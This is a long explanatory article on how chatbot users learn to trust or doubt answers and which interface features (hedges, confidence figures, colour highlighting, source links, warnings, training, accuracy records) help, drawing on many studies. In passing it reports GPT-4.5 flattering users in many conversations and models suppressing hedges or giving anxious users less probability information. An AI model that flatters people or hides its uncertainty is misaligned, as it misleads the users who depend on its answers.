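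Unchanged trust doesn't necessarily mean people failed to learn. Some were sceptical from the start, and someone who already expects one answer in five to be wrong has no reason to trust the system less after finding a wrong one. Ryser and colleagues conclude that most users changed how they used ChatGPT instead of losing trust in it. For example, some now use it only as an aid, or have gone back to Google for facts.

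The 31% is uncertain too, because at least two of these respondents seem to have lost trust only when they read the survey's example of a hallucination. One, who mentioned having had many texts summarised, wrote, "Damn, now I have even less trust". That person had presumably used ChatGPT for some time without learning from experience that its summaries might be wrong.

Another respondent wrote, "I haven't noticed them, but I can't rule out being affected". This is the right conclusion for someone who doesn't check. 38% said they always check, 51% sometimes and 11% never. The 38% figure is probably too high, since some people who claimed to check everything also said they accepted ChatGPT's summaries as they were.

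Many users who check selectively do so when an answer looks wrong or when a lot depends on it. This is a sensible use of limited time, but it gives them a distorted picture of the system. Someone who checks only the answers that look odd will find many errors in those and miss any in the rest, so she may learn that her suspicions are usually right without learning how often the answers she trusts are wrong.

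### Which tasks tell the user that an answer was wrong

Jones and colleagues point out that people mostly ask language models about things they don't already know, and that they often learn of errors late, unclearly or not at all. How much users can learn from experience therefore depends on the task.

| Task | What the user soon finds out | What may stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a small program | Whether it runs and gives the expected result | Failures with unusual input, security flaws |
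| Cooking from a recipe | Whether the dish is good | Whether the advice on storing leftovers is safe |
| Applying for a job | Whether she gets an interview | Whether the chatbot's advice made any difference |
| Taking two medicines together | Usually, that she feels fine | Whether the combination was safe |
| Signing a contract | Nothing, unless there is a dispute | Whether the explanation of a clause was right |
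| Reading about history | Nothing, unless she looks it up | Whether the event happened as described |

The important difference is how often a wrong answer has a result the user can see. Suppose an answer is 60% likely to be right before she acts on it, and that a right answer never causes trouble. If the answer is a piece of code and wrong code visibly fails four times in five, then code that works is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2), or about 88%, likely to be right. If the answer is about two medicines and wrong advice causes noticeable harm in one case in fifty, feeling fine afterwards raises the chance from 60% to only 60.5%. She might follow a lot of bad advice without having a reason to doubt her chatbot.

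When errors in medicine or law are corrected, the consequences for the user can be serious. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, note that courts in several countries have punished lawyers for filing documents with citations that an AI system had invented. If nobody checks the citations in a lawyer's first few such filings, the lawyer may wrongly conclude that the system is reliable.

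Users can't reliably judge how well a system helped them by how satisfied they feel; they need to know the outcome. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment in which people chose between cars using either a language model or an ordinary search engine. Those who used the language model enjoyed the experience more, even when their decisions were less accurate.

Users who can easily check a system's answer may still not learn whether the system was worth using. Qi and Wang mention a 2025 experiment by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in which experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI tools. The programmers could see whether their code worked but not how long the same task would have taken without the tools, and afterwards they still believed the tools had saved them time.

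A user who has lost faith in a system has a similar problem, because she stops collecting evidence about it. If she ignores its advice, she rarely finds out that the advice was right. Qi and Wang cite a mathematical analysis by de Véricourt and Gurkan which shows that people who supervise a machine may never learn whether it is better than they are, partly because they don't try it often enough. Too little trust may last even in settings where visible mistakes can correct too much trust.

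### How much a user can learn from answers she has checked

When users get feedback, a fairly small number of answers can be informative. Suppose the woman thinks her chatbot's accuracy on questions about medicines is equally likely to be 95% or 60%. She asks the pharmacist to check its next ten answers about medicines. If all ten are right, the chance that its accuracy is 95% rises from 50% to 99%. If nine are right, the chance rises to 89%.

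This works only if she checks every answer, or picks the ones to check at random, and if the pharmacist is a good judge of them. Smaller differences also take far more answers to detect. If the system's accuracy were either 95% or 80%, ten right answers in a row would make her only 85% sure that it was 95%. Few users keep such records, so most will go by whichever mistakes they happen to remember, unless someone else keeps count for them, for instance by displaying the system's past accuracy.

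Her experience applies only to questions like the ones she checked. After a year of recipes that worked, she still knows little about how reliable the chatbot is on ibuprofen. Her success with recipes may even mislead her if she expects the chatbot to be about equally good at everything, as people tended to in the trivia experiment by Kelly and colleagues.

The system can also change while a user is learning about it. Jones and colleagues used GPT-4.5 for their first three experiments but had to switch to GPT-5 for the fourth because OpenAI had retired the older model. On the same questions, GPT-4.5 flattered people in 40% of conversations and GPT-5 in 8%. A user who had learned to discount GPT-4.5's flattery would have had to start again with GPT-5, perhaps without knowing that the model had changed.

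## Marking doubt and sources on each answer

The company behind a chatbot could spare its users some of this learning. It can test the system on questions with known answers, and it controls what appears with each reply. The reply about ibuprofen could open with "I'm not sure", give a confidence percentage, show its most doubtful sentence in orange or link to the leaflet for the woman's tablets. The company could also show nine other attempts at the same question beside the reply, or a reminder below it that the system makes mistakes.

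Any of these markings could make users more suspicious. That helps only if they reject more wrong answers without rejecting too many right ones, so an experiment that reports only a fall in trust doesn't show whether the marking helped.

### A hedge on every answer

Suppose a chatbot gets 80 of 100 questions right, and its designer can choose which answers begin with a hedge.

| Answers with a hedge | Share of hedged answers that are right | Share of other answers that are right |
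|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 80% | (none left) |
| 20 picked at random | 80% | 80% |
| 20 that include 12 of the 20 wrong ones | 40% | 90% |

A user who knows the chatbot's record should think any answer is 80% likely to be right before she sees whether it has a hedge. Seeing whether it has one should change her estimate only in the third row.

Now suppose a wrong answer does three times as much harm as a right one does good. She should then accept an answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right. In the first two cases she should accept all 100 answers, which gains her 80 units and loses her 60, for a net gain of 20. In the third she should accept only the 80 answers without a hedge, which gains her 72 units and loses her 24, for a net gain of 48.

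Any mark of doubt, including a percentage or a colour, can help a user choose between answers only as far as the signal behind it separates right answers from wrong ones, however clearly it is displayed. A hedge on every answer might still lower the expectations of someone who overrates the chatbot, but like Anna, who rated everything at 80%, she wouldn't know which answers to drop. An uninformative mark can also prompt her to look for better evidence elsewhere.

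### Hedges in the text

Developers can instruct or train a model to hedge in any reply without changing the interface. *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the first large experiments on how users respond to hedging. The researchers asked 404 people in the United States eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. One group had no AI help, and the other three saw answers they had collected from Microsoft's Copilot in July 2023, four of them right and four wrong.

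One of these three groups saw no hedges. For the other two, the researchers added a hedge to half of the answers at random, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me") or in an impersonal form ("It's not clear, but it seems like"). Everyone could open the linked sources and search the web.

Participants answered correctly 64% of the time with unhedged AI answers, 68% with some impersonal hedges, 73% with some first-person hedges and 74% with no AI at all. Of the two kinds of hedge, only first-person hedges improved accuracy significantly over unhedged answers, but the difference between the two kinds was not significant. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that "I'm not sure" makes people more accurate than "it's not clear".

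The next table gives the researchers' estimates of how often participants' final answers were right, depending on whether the system was.

| What participants saw | System right | System wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI answer | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| AI answer, in the group without hedges | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| First-person group, answer without a hedge | 92.2% | 43.6% |
| First-person group, answer with a hedge | 89.2% | 52.0% |
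| Impersonal group, answer without a hedge | 94.8% | 32.8% |
| Impersonal group, answer with a hedge | 83.1% | 48.0% |

Random hedges helped even though they carried no information about which answers were wrong, probably because they led people to check other sources. In the first-person group, 34% said they had searched the web when the answer had a hedge, compared with 23% when it didn't. That group also did better on unhedged wrong answers than the group that saw no hedges, perhaps because seeing "I'm not sure" on some answers made people warier of the rest.

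Random hedges also looked good because the system was wrong half of the time. A first-person hedge gained 8.4 points on wrong answers and lost 3.0 on right ones. At those rates, it stops helping once the system is right more than about 74% of the time (8.4/(8.4 + 3.0)). The impersonal hedge gained 15.2 points and lost 11.7, so its limit is about 57%. These limits are rough because each group had only about 90 people and the researchers hadn't planned to split the results this way. But random hedges are unlikely to help a chatbot that gets 90% of such questions right.

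A company also has a commercial reason to avoid hedges. On a five-point scale, participants' wish to use the system averaged 3.25 without hedges, 2.91 with first-person hedges and 3.36 with impersonal ones. A hedge's wording may therefore affect whether people come back more than whether they get the answer right.

Users may also misunderstand why a hedge is there. Of the 186 people who saw hedges, 102 thought the system could not answer that particular question properly. A few thought it was protecting itself from blame or following a rule against giving medical advice. Someone who reads a hedge as legal caution has little reason to check the answer.

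A model's hedges are more useful than random ones only if it hedges more when it is more likely to be wrong. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) cites 2024 research which found that models' hedges don't reliably match their internal confidence. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) reviews studies in which models hedged little because they favoured decisive, helpful-sounding answers. It also describes a study in which models were less likely to explain probabilities when a situation was more severe or the user sounded anxious. If chatbots still behave this way, a frightened user may get less help in judging a risk than a calm one.

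In the later experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, readers told right answers from wrong ones more successfully when the wording matched the model's internal confidence, which suggests that better hedges could help them.

### Numerical confidence

A percentage is more precise than a hedge. If the woman needs to be 90% sure before she takes ibuprofen, she can accept an answer marked 95% and wait for the pharmacist if it is marked 80%. "I'm not sure" could mean 80% or 40%. However, Kim and colleagues cite research showing that even experts often misread numbers and charts that show uncertainty, and that people tend to prefer words.

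The confidence figure must also vary with the model's accuracy. According to *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, a 2023 study found that models gave an average confidence of 94%, whatever the quality of their explanations. Like a hedge on every answer, a figure that hardly changes doesn't help people tell which answers to trust, though it reassures them instead of worrying them. Rescaling wouldn't fix this, because it can't separate answers that all received the same figure.

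Experiments with older AI systems have had mixed results on whether showing confidence percentages improves decisions. Kim and colleagues cite one by Bansal and colleagues in which people did better when they saw the system's confidence. Palod and colleagues cite another, by Zhang and colleagues, in which the percentages brought people's trust closer to the system's accuracy but didn't improve their decisions. They explain that people couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones when the confidence was similar.

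Both results are possible, because a percentage changes a sensible decision only if it crosses the user's threshold for accepting an answer. Suppose a user would be right 60% of the time on her own and a system marks all its answers between 65% and 75%. Even if every figure is well calibrated, she should take the system's answer each time, as she would if she knew only that it was right 70% of the time overall. If some answers were marked 40% and others 90%, she could use her own judgment on those marked 40%.

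Neither summary reports the effects on right and wrong answers separately. Users may also believe inflated percentages, since the people who learned to discount them in Li and Steyvers' experiment got feedback after every round.

### Highlighting the doubtful part

A reply may contain one wrong figure among twenty correct statements. A percentage for the whole reply won't show which one is wrong, but colour can. Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* by asking people which of two SUVs had more cargo space for its length.

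Their first experiment showed why users might need the help. On easy car comparisons, people did about equally well with an ordinary search engine (92% right) and an AI search tool that ran on GPT-3.5 (95%). On a comparison that the AI tool often got wrong, 93% of those using the search engine chose the right car, but only 47% of those using the AI tool did. Both groups still rated their results as about equally reliable.

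In the second experiment, 120 people used an AI tool for three comparisons. One group saw plain text. Another saw measurements in red if the model had given them a probability of 50% or less as it wrote them. The third saw the same red marks, with the remaining measurements in green. All three groups did well on the first two comparisons, which were easy. On the third, the tool's first reply often contained a wrong measurement, and 26% of the plain-text group chose the right car, compared with 53% of the group that saw red marks and 58% of the group that saw red and green.

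Highlighting therefore doubled the success rate, but there were only two cars to choose from, so someone tossing a coin would have been right 50% of the time. The marks stopped many people from following a wrong answer but didn't lead most of them to the right one.

People who succeeded usually did so by asking again. Among those who had asked the tool to compare the cars directly, 24 people with highlighting made 5 useful follow-up queries on the second comparison, where the measurements were right, and 31 made 15 on the third. In the plain-text group, only 2 of 19 made one. So red marks prompted more checking, though many people still accepted a number the tool had marked as doubtful.

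The researchers had made the marks unusually trustworthy. They secretly gave the model the correct measurements for every query except the first one on the third comparison, so answers marked in red were usually wrong, and asking again usually produced the right number. The woman's chatbot, however, may repeat its mistake if she asks again about ibuprofen. The experiment also provides little evidence about the harm highlighting can do when an answer is right, because participants rarely saw a right answer in red.

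Ordinary developers have to find their own signal of doubt. The probability a model assigns to a piece of text is a questionable signal, since the model may be sure of a fact but unsure how to word it. Spatharioti and colleagues reduced this problem by marking only numbers. They had to use the older GPT-3 because the interfaces to later OpenAI models didn't provide the probabilities they needed. They also cite an experiment with programmers in which highlighting code that someone was likely to edit worked better than highlighting code the model had given a low probability. A developer with records of past errors may therefore do better to predict errors directly.

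A system can also compare each statement with the web. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed 4,927 US adults Google's AI answers to nine questions on subjects such as gun control, inflation and vaccine schedules. About 800 saw statements in green if a web search had found similar content, or in orange if it had found conflicting content or nothing relevant. The researchers chose the statements and added the colours themselves.

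Highlighting lowered average trust by 0.16 points on a seven-point scale. Trust was another 0.34 points lower for answers with only orange marks than for those with both colours. People who saw the highlighting spent about five seconds less on each question than people who saw the same answers without colours. Doubt therefore led to less reading here, although it led to more queries in the car experiment.

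The difference may be due to what participants could do about their doubts. The people choosing cars had a decision to make and a tool they could ask. Li and Aral's participants only had to rate each answer, and the highlighted answers had no links. The experiment doesn't show whether the lower trust was an improvement, because the researchers didn't compare trust in right and wrong answers.

### Links to sources

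A link lets users check an answer against something other than the model. This works only if the system can search and the linked page supports the claim. In 2025, Kim and colleagues, who had earlier watched 16 people use ChatGPT, tested how links and explanations affected 308 US adults. Each person answered eight difficult yes-or-no questions with help from "Theta", a fictional AI system that was right on four of them. Depending on the question, Theta's answer came with an explanation, three links, both or neither.

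| What came with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

In the top row, people agreed with wrong answers more often than right ones because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong, so the wrong answers seemed more plausible. An explanation raised agreement with both kinds of answer. Links raised agreement with right answers by about 6 points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10.

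Most chatbots already explain their answers, so a designer should compare the second row with the fourth. Adding links to an explanation raised agreement with right answers by less than 2 points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by about 6. Both changes are improvements, but more than three-quarters of people still agreed with the wrong answer.

One reason is that 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a link, while only 45 clicked every time they could. When Theta was wrong, participants who clicked still followed its answer 63% of the time. The other 37% of their answers were right, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't click and about 20% when there were no links. People who click may be more careful to begin with, so the links may not explain the whole difference. Those who clicked also spent about twice as long on the question.

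People's own reports would have overstated how much they checked the sources. In the 2024 experiment on hedges, participants said they had used the linked sources for about two-thirds of the answers, but they had clicked on a link for only about a third. One participant explained that an answer must be right "if the link title gave the same answer".

The links in the 2025 experiment were also better than users can count on. All of them led to real, relevant pages, which were mostly accurate, so a careful reader could often find out when Theta was wrong. If a chatbot is wrong because it relied on an inaccurate page, the link will lead the reader to the same mistake and seem to confirm it.

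Links can also reassure people who don't open them. In Li and Aral's experiment, links raised trust by 0.09 points out of seven. Replacing one link in an answer with a broken or irrelevant one made no detectable difference to trust, even among people who saw the bad link on the first question, when participants spent the most time and clicked the most. Li and Aral conclude that links raise trust even when they are invalid. Their results support this for one bad link among good ones, but they didn't test answers in which every link was bad.

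*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) found that people rated answers with random citations as less trustworthy than answers with valid ones. Perhaps an unrelated citation is easier to notice than a single dead link. In the same experiment, one citation raised trust compared with none, but five raised it no further. A designer who wants users to check an answer would therefore lose little trust by showing only the page that best supports it.

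The effect Li and Aral found was also small, and it varied by subject. Links did not significantly change trust in the answer about vaccine schedules, the closest of their nine questions to the woman's. Links had more effect on people without a college degree, who may be less able to judge the linked pages.

A link also doesn't show that the model weighed the page sensibly. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, told them that a named news source gave a certain figure, and asked again. The models changed their answers only slightly more for reliable sources than for unreliable ones. A source's popularity affected them about twice as much as its reliability, though neither had much effect. Larger and newer models were better at resisting false figures but no better at telling reliable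 sources from unreliable ones.

Developers can do something about this, since some models improved when the researchers told them to rate the source's reliability before answering. Users would probably welcome the change. In the same study's survey of 299 US users, most agreed that a model should give more weight to reliable sources and said they would trust it less if it didn't.

### Contradictions and repeated attempts

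Sometimes a reply contains a contradiction that shows it is wrong. Asked whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, Theta said yes, then put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million, which makes Brazil's share about half. Three of the 12 explanations Kim and colleagues collected for wrong answers contained a contradiction like this. Participants agreed with 70% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83% of those with consistent ones.

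The researchers suggest that interfaces could point out such contradictions. Their figures give some idea of the possible benefit, but the contradictions occurred in only three questions, which may have differed from the others in other ways. None of the explanations for right answers contained a contradiction, so the experiment can't show how often people would reject a right answer because of one. Seven in ten people agreed with the wrong answer despite the contradiction. Some may not have noticed it, and a visible mark might help them.

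A designer can also have the model answer the same question several times and show the answers together to reveal contradictions. This doesn't require access to the model's internal probabilities, but ten attempts take about ten times as much computing as one. Readers also need help to tell whether ten long replies agree, so a practical display would probably show one reply and a count, such as "9 of 10 attempts gave this answer".

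Many people would misread "9 of 10" as a 90% chance of being right, which would have been far too high for GPT-4.1 on Ding's hard science questions. A better display would show how often the model has been right at that count, for example "when this model gives the same answer this often on such questions, it is right about half the time". A low count would be more useful than a high one, since disagreement was more informative than agreement.

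The display could also make errors that the model repeats every time more convincing, by presenting them as confirmed.

### General warnings

A line saying that the system can make mistakes requires nothing from the model and applies equally to every question, so it can't help a user tell right answers from wrong ones. It can at most lower her overall trust or persuade her to check.

Li and Aral tested something similar. Before seeing the answers, 812 participants read a short description of AI search adapted from Google's own. It listed advantages, such as support from "high-quality web results", and limitations, such as misinterpreting sources and getting facts wrong. On average, the description barely changed trust (by about 0.01 points out of seven), though people who had never used generative AI trusted the answers more after reading it. The text gave more space to the advantages, so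 a plain warning might have worked better, but a company writing its own notice has an incentive to mention the advantages too.

Even a warning that reduces overreliance may do so by making people doubt right answers as well as wrong ones. Palod and colleagues cite a study by Bo and colleagues that compared several ways to make people more careful with a language model's advice. These measures reduced overreliance but did not improve appropriate reliance, which is what one would expect if people had come to doubt both kinds of answer.

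A warning could still help someone who doesn't know that chatbots invent things, like the survey respondent who seems to have learned it from the survey itself. But that person needs to be told only once, and people who see the same warning under every reply will presumably stop noticing it.

### What the main chatbots show

When Kim and colleagues collected their material in the summer of 2024, ChatGPT gave no links with any of its answers, even though it could search the web, while the AI search engine Perplexity gave five to ten with each. By 2025, they described links as increasingly common in general chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini.

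Many people also see AI answers with links in their search results, without opening a chatbot. When Li and Aral ran more than 11,000 real search queries through Google in seven countries, 51% of the health queries returned an AI answer. The linked pages did not always support the answers. The answer on how often adults need vaccines gave the recommended ages for a certain booster as 19 to 26, but the page it cited gave a much wider range.

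Palod and colleagues note that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic also show users what seems to be a summary of the model's reasoning. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini have all carried a standing notice that they can make mistakes. None of these displays shows how likely a particular answer is to be right.

Li and Aral describe a Gemini feature that comes closest to marking doubt on individual statements. It uses colours to show where a web search has found supporting or conflicting content, so it doesn't rely on the model's own confidence estimates. But supporting content is good evidence only if the page is reliable, and a common mistake about ibuprofen could easily appear on many pages.

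## Guiding users across many questions, and testing whether it works

A mark of doubt on one reply can help the woman with the blood pressure tablets judge that reply, but she will ask the chatbot many other questions. So the company could also try to correct her understanding of the system as a whole. Before she starts, it could show her typical questions the chatbot gets wrong. It could also publish accuracy figures for each type of question, display a record of past errors, or make her commit to her own answer before she sees the chatbot's. Researchers have tried all of these, and *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of such measures, describes the results as mixed.

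### Teaching people where a system fails

In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar and colleagues (2023) designed lessons for people who had to spot traffic lights in blurred photographs with help from an image recognition system. An algorithm first found groups of similar photographs where people should either rely on the system or ignore it, and a language model described each group. In each lesson, the learner judged one photograph, found out whether she and the system had been right, and then read the description of the group it came from. At the end, she repeated the lessons she had got wrong.

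These lessons made people more accurate with the image system, but similar lessons didn't help when GPT-3.5 was advising people on multiple-choice exam questions. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) investigated why. The automatic descriptions of GPT-3.5's weaknesses were often too vague. The measure of success was also a problem, because a learner may correctly expect the model to fail on a question but have no better answer of her own, so her score stays the same.

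Stringham and colleagues asked 20 people to say, for each of 20 questions, whether they would use the model. After the lessons, 18 of the 20 were better at predicting when it would fail. The group's success rose from 13% to 87% on questions about global facts but fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios, apparently because they applied the descriptions to questions that didn't fit them. There was no comparison group, and participants saw the same questions both times, so practice may explain some of the gain. The participants were doctoral students in language technology and their friends, who are not very typical users.

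A short text for ordinary users did worse. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) randomly assigned 36 Estonian pupils in their last year of school to read either a brief description of ChatGPT or a longer text with examples of its mistakes. The pupils then solved eight mathematics puzzles with advice from ChatGPT, half of it wrong. Those who had read the longer text accepted 49% of the wrong advice, compared with 56% in the other group, a difference that could easily be chance. They also rejected 37% of the right advice, compared with 19% in the other group.

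Practice may work better than reading. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) studied 116 French pupils aged about 13 to 15. Some attended a two-hour workshop where they learned how language models fail and practised judging replies and asking again. Two days later, all the pupils solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested question to send, and half of the suggestions left out information the chatbot needed.

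Pupils who attended the workshop accepted 52% of the poor suggestions, compared with 67% for the other pupils. They accepted nearly as many of the good suggestions (74%, compared with 79%). After accepting a poor suggestion, they asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% for the other pupils. They were also better at judging whether the chatbot's replies were correct. However, the school assigned whole classes according to the timetable, and 27 pupils who had attended the workshop missed the test, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The workshop also took two hours, far longer than most people would spend on training before first using a chatbot.

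What people learn seems to matter, as well as how long they spend learning it. Blanchard and colleagues found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures they reviewed. In one study, the notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its advice on diagnoses. Descriptions of where a system tends to fail looked more promising. In a 2023 study by Cabrera and colleagues, such descriptions helped people catch errors in three tasks.

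### Accuracy by type of task

Developers already publish test scores, but these mean little to most people. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) gives the example of an 85% score on a standard test and calls for simpler summaries of what users can expect from a model.

The traffic light lessons came with a card that partly did this. It gave the system's average accuracy as 78%, with 90% for photographs containing more than five traffic lights and 62% for those containing one to four. Someone who needed to be 75% sure would accept every answer if she knew only the average, but with the separate figures she would reject the answers for photographs with one to four lights. The card also gave the average accuracy of people working alone, 72%, which the plain "black box" presentation that Dreyfuss and Raux tested did not include.

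Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) compared an overall figure with a more specific one in *Beyond Predictions*. They asked 272 people to judge whether someone earned more than $80,000 a year from details such as age and occupation. Most participants had advice from a statistical model that was right 80% of the time. After each decision, all participants learned whether they had been right.

| What participants saw | Decisions that were right |
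|---|---|
| No advice | 78.0% |
| Advice only | 79.0% |
| Advice, and a statement that it is right 80% of the time | 79.6% |
| Advice, and its accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |
| Advice, and the model's confidence | 82.5% |

Someone who always followed the advice would have been right 80% of the time, so only the last two groups did better than the model alone. The overall figure raised the odds that participants followed the advice by about a third, whether the advice was right or wrong, though the increase for wrong advice could be due to chance. Because the figure described all the advice together, it gave participants no reason to doubt one piece more than another.

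The figure for similar people did give them a reason, but it could also mislead them. Behzad and colleagues selected the incorrect advice so that half of it came with a figure below 80% and half with a higher one. Compared with the advice-only group, participants who saw these figures were less likely to follow incorrect advice when the figure was low and more likely to follow it when the figure was high.

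In this experiment, the computer decided which people were similar. A chatbot user who consults a published list has to decide for herself which category her question belongs to. Suppose the company's list gives 95% for questions about common medicines and 60% for questions about drug interactions. The woman with the tablets is asking about a very common medicine, so she might easily look up the 95% figure when she needs the 60% one. The learners in the study by Stringham and colleagues made the same sort of mistake. The company could avoid it by classifying each question automatically and showing the figure beside the reply.

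### A visible record of past errors

An interface could show users a running count of a system's mistakes. The trivia experiment by Kelly and colleagues suggests roughly how fast people would learn from such a record. Participants saw the AI system's score after each set of 12 questions. They changed their estimates quickly over the first four to six sets (48 to 72 questions) and slowly after that. By the end, they still rated the more accurate AI systems about 0.6 points out of 12 higher than they rated people with similar scores.

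*Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025) tested a chart of the user's and the AI system's results over time. In the experiment, 108 people answered 20 questions about planning meals for someone with diabetes. They answered each question alone, then with the AI system's suggestion, and then with one of six aids, such as the chart. The 18 people who saw the chart became somewhat more accurate, but the group was too small to show whether the chart helped or the improvement was chance (p = .092).

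Someone also has to mark the answers that go into a record. Researchers have an answer key, and a company has one for its test questions, but nobody marks the answers to most of the questions users ask. If the company relied on users to report errors, the record might show many failed computer programs and hardly any bad advice about medicines, so the chatbot would look safest on the subjects where users are least able to catch its mistakes.

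But a list of failures could drive people away from a system that is better than their alternative, as seeing a model's errors did in experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues. A fair record would include the number of answers, the number of errors, and how often people fail at the same task.

### Answering first, or stopping to think

Surgeons and pilots use checklists to interrupt hasty decisions, and some doctors take a "diagnostic time-out" before settling on a diagnosis. Designers of AI systems call such steps cognitive forcing functions. In the best-known early experiment, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found that these functions reduced overreliance more than ordinary explanations did. But *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) reports that people often found the most effective ones frustrating or cumbersome.

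One such step is to make users answer before they see the system's answer. This gives them something to compare it with, but they still have to decide which answer is better. Chen and colleagues' participants had trouble with this, and gave up right answers at about the same rate as they corrected wrong ones. When their first answer was right and the AI system then suggested a wrong one, they gave up the right answer in 94 of 203 cases (46%). When they were wrong and the system was right, they corrected themselves in 200 of 481 cases (42%). Everyone in the study answered first, so we can't tell from it whether they would have done even worse without this step.

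Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, also had all 400 participants answer before seeing any advice, and tested what further changes would add. Some participants saw ordinary advice from GPT-4o. Others saw the same advice with a reminder to verify it, or a version that argued for an answer but left readers to work out what it was. The table covers cases where the advice on a logic question differed from the participant's first answer.

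| Form of the advice | Switched to right advice | Switched to wrong advice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66% | 56% | 10 points |
| With a reminder to verify it | 71% | 44% | 27 points |
| Answer implied but not stated | 58% | 37% | 21 points |

Only the reminder improved how well participants chose between right and wrong advice by a statistically significant amount. That is surprisingly good for a general warning, but the result rests on two logic questions, and Bo and colleagues caution that the effect may fade with repetition. When participants estimated how many beans were in a jar, no version clearly helped.

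In the bean task, participants who had to work out an implied answer spent nearly twice as long on the advice, relative to their first attempt, as those who got ordinary advice. They also followed good advice less often, perhaps because finding the answer in it was too much trouble. Participants rated both altered versions as less helpful than ordinary advice.

The kind of thinking an extra step demands may matter more than the delay it causes. Ghosh and colleagues asked 214 people to review plans and drafts that an AI system had written, some of which contained planted errors. One group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, and another had to say what would happen if a step in it changed. The first group accepted fewer flawed drafts than the second, but neither differed clearly from people who did no exercise. After the researchers adjusted for the tasks and for participants'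 habits of thought, the group that identified assumptions judged less accurately than people who did no exercise, so the evidence for either exercise is weak. People found the "what if" exercise more helpful, although the group that did it missed the most errors, so designers shouldn't choose between such exercises by asking users which they prefer.

Telling people to be critical doesn't seem to help. In *Interacting with fallible AI*, Peters and Scharlau (2025) had people classify images with AI advice that got worse during the experiment, and told some of them to stay sceptical and review each piece of advice. TRR 318's *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI?*, a summary from the researchers' own project, reports that this instruction tended to make performance worse.

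A forced step also takes time on every question, including the many that the system gets right. A company could reduce the delay by adding the step only where a mistake could do serious harm. The woman might accept a pause before advice about combining medicines, but she would soon tire of one before every recipe.

### What happens when the model changes

Lessons and accuracy figures describe a particular model. Stringham and colleagues identified which of 49 school mathematics skills a model got wrong at least a third of the time. GPT-3.5 had five such skills, which accounted for 38% of its errors. The newer GPT-4o had one, which accounted for 11% of its errors. Lessons based on GPT-3.5 would therefore have warned GPT-4o users away from at least four skills that GPT-4o got wrong less than a third of the time.

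The same figures suggest that better models may be harder to teach people about. Most of GPT-4o's errors were scattered among skills it usually got right, so a short list of weaknesses would have missed nearly nine in ten errors.

An outdated accuracy figure can lead users to trust a chatbot too little or too much. Suppose the company's website says that the chatbot gets 60% of questions about drug interactions right, but a new version gets 90% right. A user who needs to be 75% sure will reject all of its answers, and lose 90 right ones for every 10 wrong ones she avoids. If the website says 90% but accuracy has fallen to 60%, she will accept all of the answers, and 40 in every 100 will be wrong. The company should therefore publish the model's version and the test date with each figure, and repeat the test whenever it changes the model.

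### How to test a change to the interface

A company should test whether anything it adds helps users make better choices. The test should use questions that participants can understand but can't answer alone, like the entrance exam problems that Palod and colleagues used. Every participant saw the same four problems, which made the groups comparable, and another four chosen at random from a larger set, so that the result didn't depend on a few problems.

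The system's answers should include right and wrong ones at about the rate users would meet in practice. Palod and colleagues made half of the answers wrong, because with a nearly perfect system even someone who accepts everything does well. This is an efficient way to collect wrong answers, but it favours any change that makes people more suspicious, and probably favoured the random hedges that Kim and colleagues tested. A realistic test needs more answers, because if the system is right 95% of the time, participants see only one wrong answer in every 20.

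Researchers should then record whether participants accept each answer, as well as how much they say they trust the system. Clerc and colleagues found that pupils' descriptions of their own attitudes and habits did not reliably predict what they did. One test can measure both, because asking about trust seems to change behavior little. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) found that people accepted wrong advice 35% of the time when they also had to report their trust and 37% when they didn't. Researchers should also record whether participants open a source and whether they find the error there, since Blanchard and colleagues point out that someone can doubt an answer without checking it, or check it and miss the mistake. Finally, they should record how long people take and whether they would use the system again, to see if the change slows people down or puts them off.

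Researchers should randomly assign participants to the old interface or a new one. Without a group that uses the old interface, they can't tell whether participants improved because of the change or because of practice.

### Seventy right answers and thirty wrong ones

Suppose a company tests three interfaces, each with 100 answers, 70 right and 30 wrong. The first is the plain chatbot, the second adds a general warning, and the third marks the answers that the company's checks suggest are doubtful.

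| | Plain | Warning | Targeted marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 70) | 65 (93%) | 50 (71%) | 63 (90%) |
| Wrong answers accepted (of 30) | 25 (83%) | 18 (60%) | 12 (40%) |
| Difference between the two rates | 10 points | 11 points | 50 points |
| Share of accepted answers that are right | 72% | 74% | 84% |

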